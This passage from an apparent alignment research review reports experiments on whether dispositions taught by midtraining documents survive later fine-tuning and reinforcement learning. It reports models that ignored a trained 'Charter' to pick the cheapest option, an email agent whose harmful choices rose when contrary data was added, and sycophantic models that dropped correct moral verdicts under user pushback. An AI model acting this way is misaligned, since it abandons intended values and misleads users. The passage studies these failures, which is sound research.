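After SFT on ambiguous examples, models trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 34 points more often according to the paper's main text, but 20 according to its full results table. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and all the models chose profit in a small majority of cases. When the model could reason before answering, the documents gave it a moderate advantage that shrank slightly over 256 steps of training.

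The model's written reasoning shows that it still remembered the documents. It often used the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned in midtraining, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers don't know whether it had lost track of some rules or was ignoring them.

The shift may have happened because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already earns the reward most reliably. Comparing total prices takes one calculation per crew, while applying the Charter takes several checks in the right order. On problems where both methods lead to the same answer, the easier one would earn the reward more often. If so, the result reflects the difficulty of the two methods as much as how well the documents' effect lasts.

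Grafting may also have weakened the documents' effect. Nutter and colleagues compared grafting with training the finished assistant directly. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the grafted version showed the intended behaviour less strongly, by an average of 32 points across four behaviours. The difference was only 7 points in a smaller Qwen model. The dispatch team also used less data for its control graft (50 million tokens) than for its Charter graft (190 million).

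The Python 4 experiments also applied reinforcement learning to a grafted Gemma model. During this training, the model's use of the rules missing from the training examples rose, unlike in the SFT experiments, but levelled off at about 20%. Its use of the rules in the examples rose above 70%. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always weaken what the documents taught, although it did much more to strengthen behaviour the model had practised.

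### How much the contrary examples prove

The dispatch world uses invented names and rules so that the model cannot rely on what it learned from the web. This also means that nothing else in pretraining supports the Charter, and the results describe a disposition that depends on the documents alone. A vast amount of ordinary text supports honesty, so documents about honest AI may need to change the model less, and their effect may be harder to override. The opposite could hold for conduct that conflicts with what the model has read about AI, as Jose and Stastny found with reward hacking.

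There is also a case for saying that the model was right to change its mind. The ambiguous examples contain no information about which motive the developer wants, so the contrary ones are the only evidence the fine-tuning provides. Treating the two motives as rival hypotheses, the odds after training would be

$$\frac{P(\text{Charter} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{Coin} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{Charter})}{P(\text{Coin})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{Charter})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{Coin})}$$

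where $x_i$ is a dispatch problem and $y_i$ the crew chosen in the example. For an ambiguous example the last fraction is 1, so 8,000 of them change nothing. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 for the Charter, which matches the 90%, and each contrary example is just 3% less likely under the Charter than under Coin. After 164 examples, the probability of the Charter is about 6%. Real networks don't do this calculation, but it shows that 2% of the data can be a lot of evidence when the other 98% is silent.

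On this reading, the model learned that the dispatch task calls for the cheapest crew, and its answers about fairness elsewhere stayed the same because the examples did not cover those questions. Developers also want to be able to correct a model with a small amount of new data. But post-training data contains mistakes, and a grader that rewards the wrong thing in 2% of cases supplies this same kind of evidence. A disposition that changes in response to such evidence would not protect against one of the main failures that alignment documents are supposed to prevent.

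Another experiment in the paper supports this. Baines and colleagues retested the email agent that Li and colleagues had trained on a model spec and then on alignment conversations, but replaced some of the conversations with ones that went against the spec. With 2% replaced, the Qwen2.5 model's rate of harmful choices rose from 6% to 31%. The newer Qwen3 model returned to the level of an ordinary assistant only when 80% of the conversations opposed the spec. The results probably differ from those of the dispatch task because the remaining conversations here actively taught the intended conduct, whereas the ambiguous dispatch examples were neutral.

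The developers' own recipes may also be better than the public ones, as Baines and colleagues say. Their instruction tuning used only about a tenth of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pipeline. Google DeepMind, for example, follows its documents with conversations in which the model demonstrates the same traits. This is also the favourable case in the dispatch experiments, where documents and fully specified fine-tuning worked well together. A better recipe might avoid the problem by making post-training agree with the documents, but that wouldn't make the documents themselves more robust.

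### Would SFT or earlier exposure resist better?

The dispatch experiments show that later training can override the effect of late documents, but to judge placement, we need to know whether the alternatives withstand it better. The email-agent experiment is the closest test for SFT because it included a Qwen2.5 model trained on the alignment conversations but no documents.

| Training | No contrary conversations (% harmful) | 2% contrary (% harmful) |
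|---|---|---|
| Alignment conversations only | 44 | 65 |
| Documents, then alignment conversations | 6 | 31 |

An ordinary assistant based on the same model made harmful choices in 67% of cases. SFT on the conversations alone reduced this by 23 points, but only 2 of those points remained with 2% contrary data. With the documents, the reduction was 61 points, of which 36 remained, so the documents made the result considerably more resistant to contrary data.

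This counts against the idea that dispositions learned from documents are unusually fragile. But the two methods weren't compared on equal terms, because the model with documents had more training in total and started out much better aligned. The contrary conversations were also mixed in with the ones that taught the good behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer finishes teaching a motive by SFT and later trains on something that opposes it.

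The dispatch study has no version that teaches the Charter through conversations before the ambiguous examples. It does include a small comparison of placements, in which a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model got the documents before instruction tuning, near the end of it, or by grafting. But the researchers then trained all three versions only on ambiguous examples. They would need to repeat the comparison with the 2% of contrary examples to find out whether placement affects resistance.

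Nobody has trained a model from scratch with the same Charter documents spread through pretraining, then given it the same contrary examples. The nearest existing tests are discouraging. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice, just as their baseline did. SafeLM, which had safety data from the start of pretraining, also failed to resist fine-tuning that directly opposed its safety training. Both tests used far more contrary data than 164 examples in 8,192, so early exposure could still help against smaller amounts.

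### Which parts of sycophancy come from post-training

Experiments with planted motives can show what later training can override. Another approach is to follow a behaviour that nobody planted as ordinary models are trained. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) follows sycophancy across 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining, taken from 30 open models.

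In each test, the model reads a short story about someone's conduct. In one story, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers insert an answer for the assistant, saying the action was wrong or acceptable, so every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives its verdict again. The sycophancy score is the rate at which the model abandons the inserted answer after disagreement, minus the rate after a neutral remark. A score of 0.54, for example, means disagreement raises the chance of a change by 54 percentage points.

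Most of the models already had much of this tendency before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the training mix. In Apertus, another open model, the score stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Post-training typically raised or lowered the score by about 0.11.

The researchers also looked at which stories made each model give way most. To compare an earlier checkpoint with the released model, they measured how well the earlier pattern predicts the later one:

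$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}(\text{profile} + \text{map})}{\text{SSE}(\text{profile})}$$

SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors on stories not used for fitting. The profile records how the checkpoint answers each story without pressure, and the map records how much each answer changes under pressure. $I$ is 0 if adding the map doesn't improve the prediction and 1 if it makes the prediction perfect.

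| Earlier checkpoint | How well it predicts the released model ($I$) |
|---|---|
| Finished base model, 29 models | Median 0.03, at most 0.31 |
| After SFT, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| After DPO | 0.78 to 0.97 |

So the pattern of sycophancy in these released models came mostly from SFT and DPO. Two assistants built on the same base could also differ greatly. After the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the chance that one Llama-based assistant changed its answer rose from 12% to 94%, while for another it rose only from 49% to 60%.

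The post-training method mattered here too. Five Olmo 3 models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO, and their base predicted much more of the final pattern ($I$ between 0.33 and 0.94). This suggests that reinforcement learning without prior SFT can leave a base model's tendencies largely in place, which is more encouraging for late placement than the dispatch results.

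The jump in Olmo 3 also shows that midtraining data can coincide with a large and lasting change in a model's behavior. But Huang and Cai observed finished training runs without changing the data themselves, and several things changed at once when midtraining began, so they can't say which of them caused the jump. For alignment documents, the safest inference is that a base model that behaves well on average after late training may still become an assistant that fails in particular situations, and that testing the base model would do little to identify those situations.
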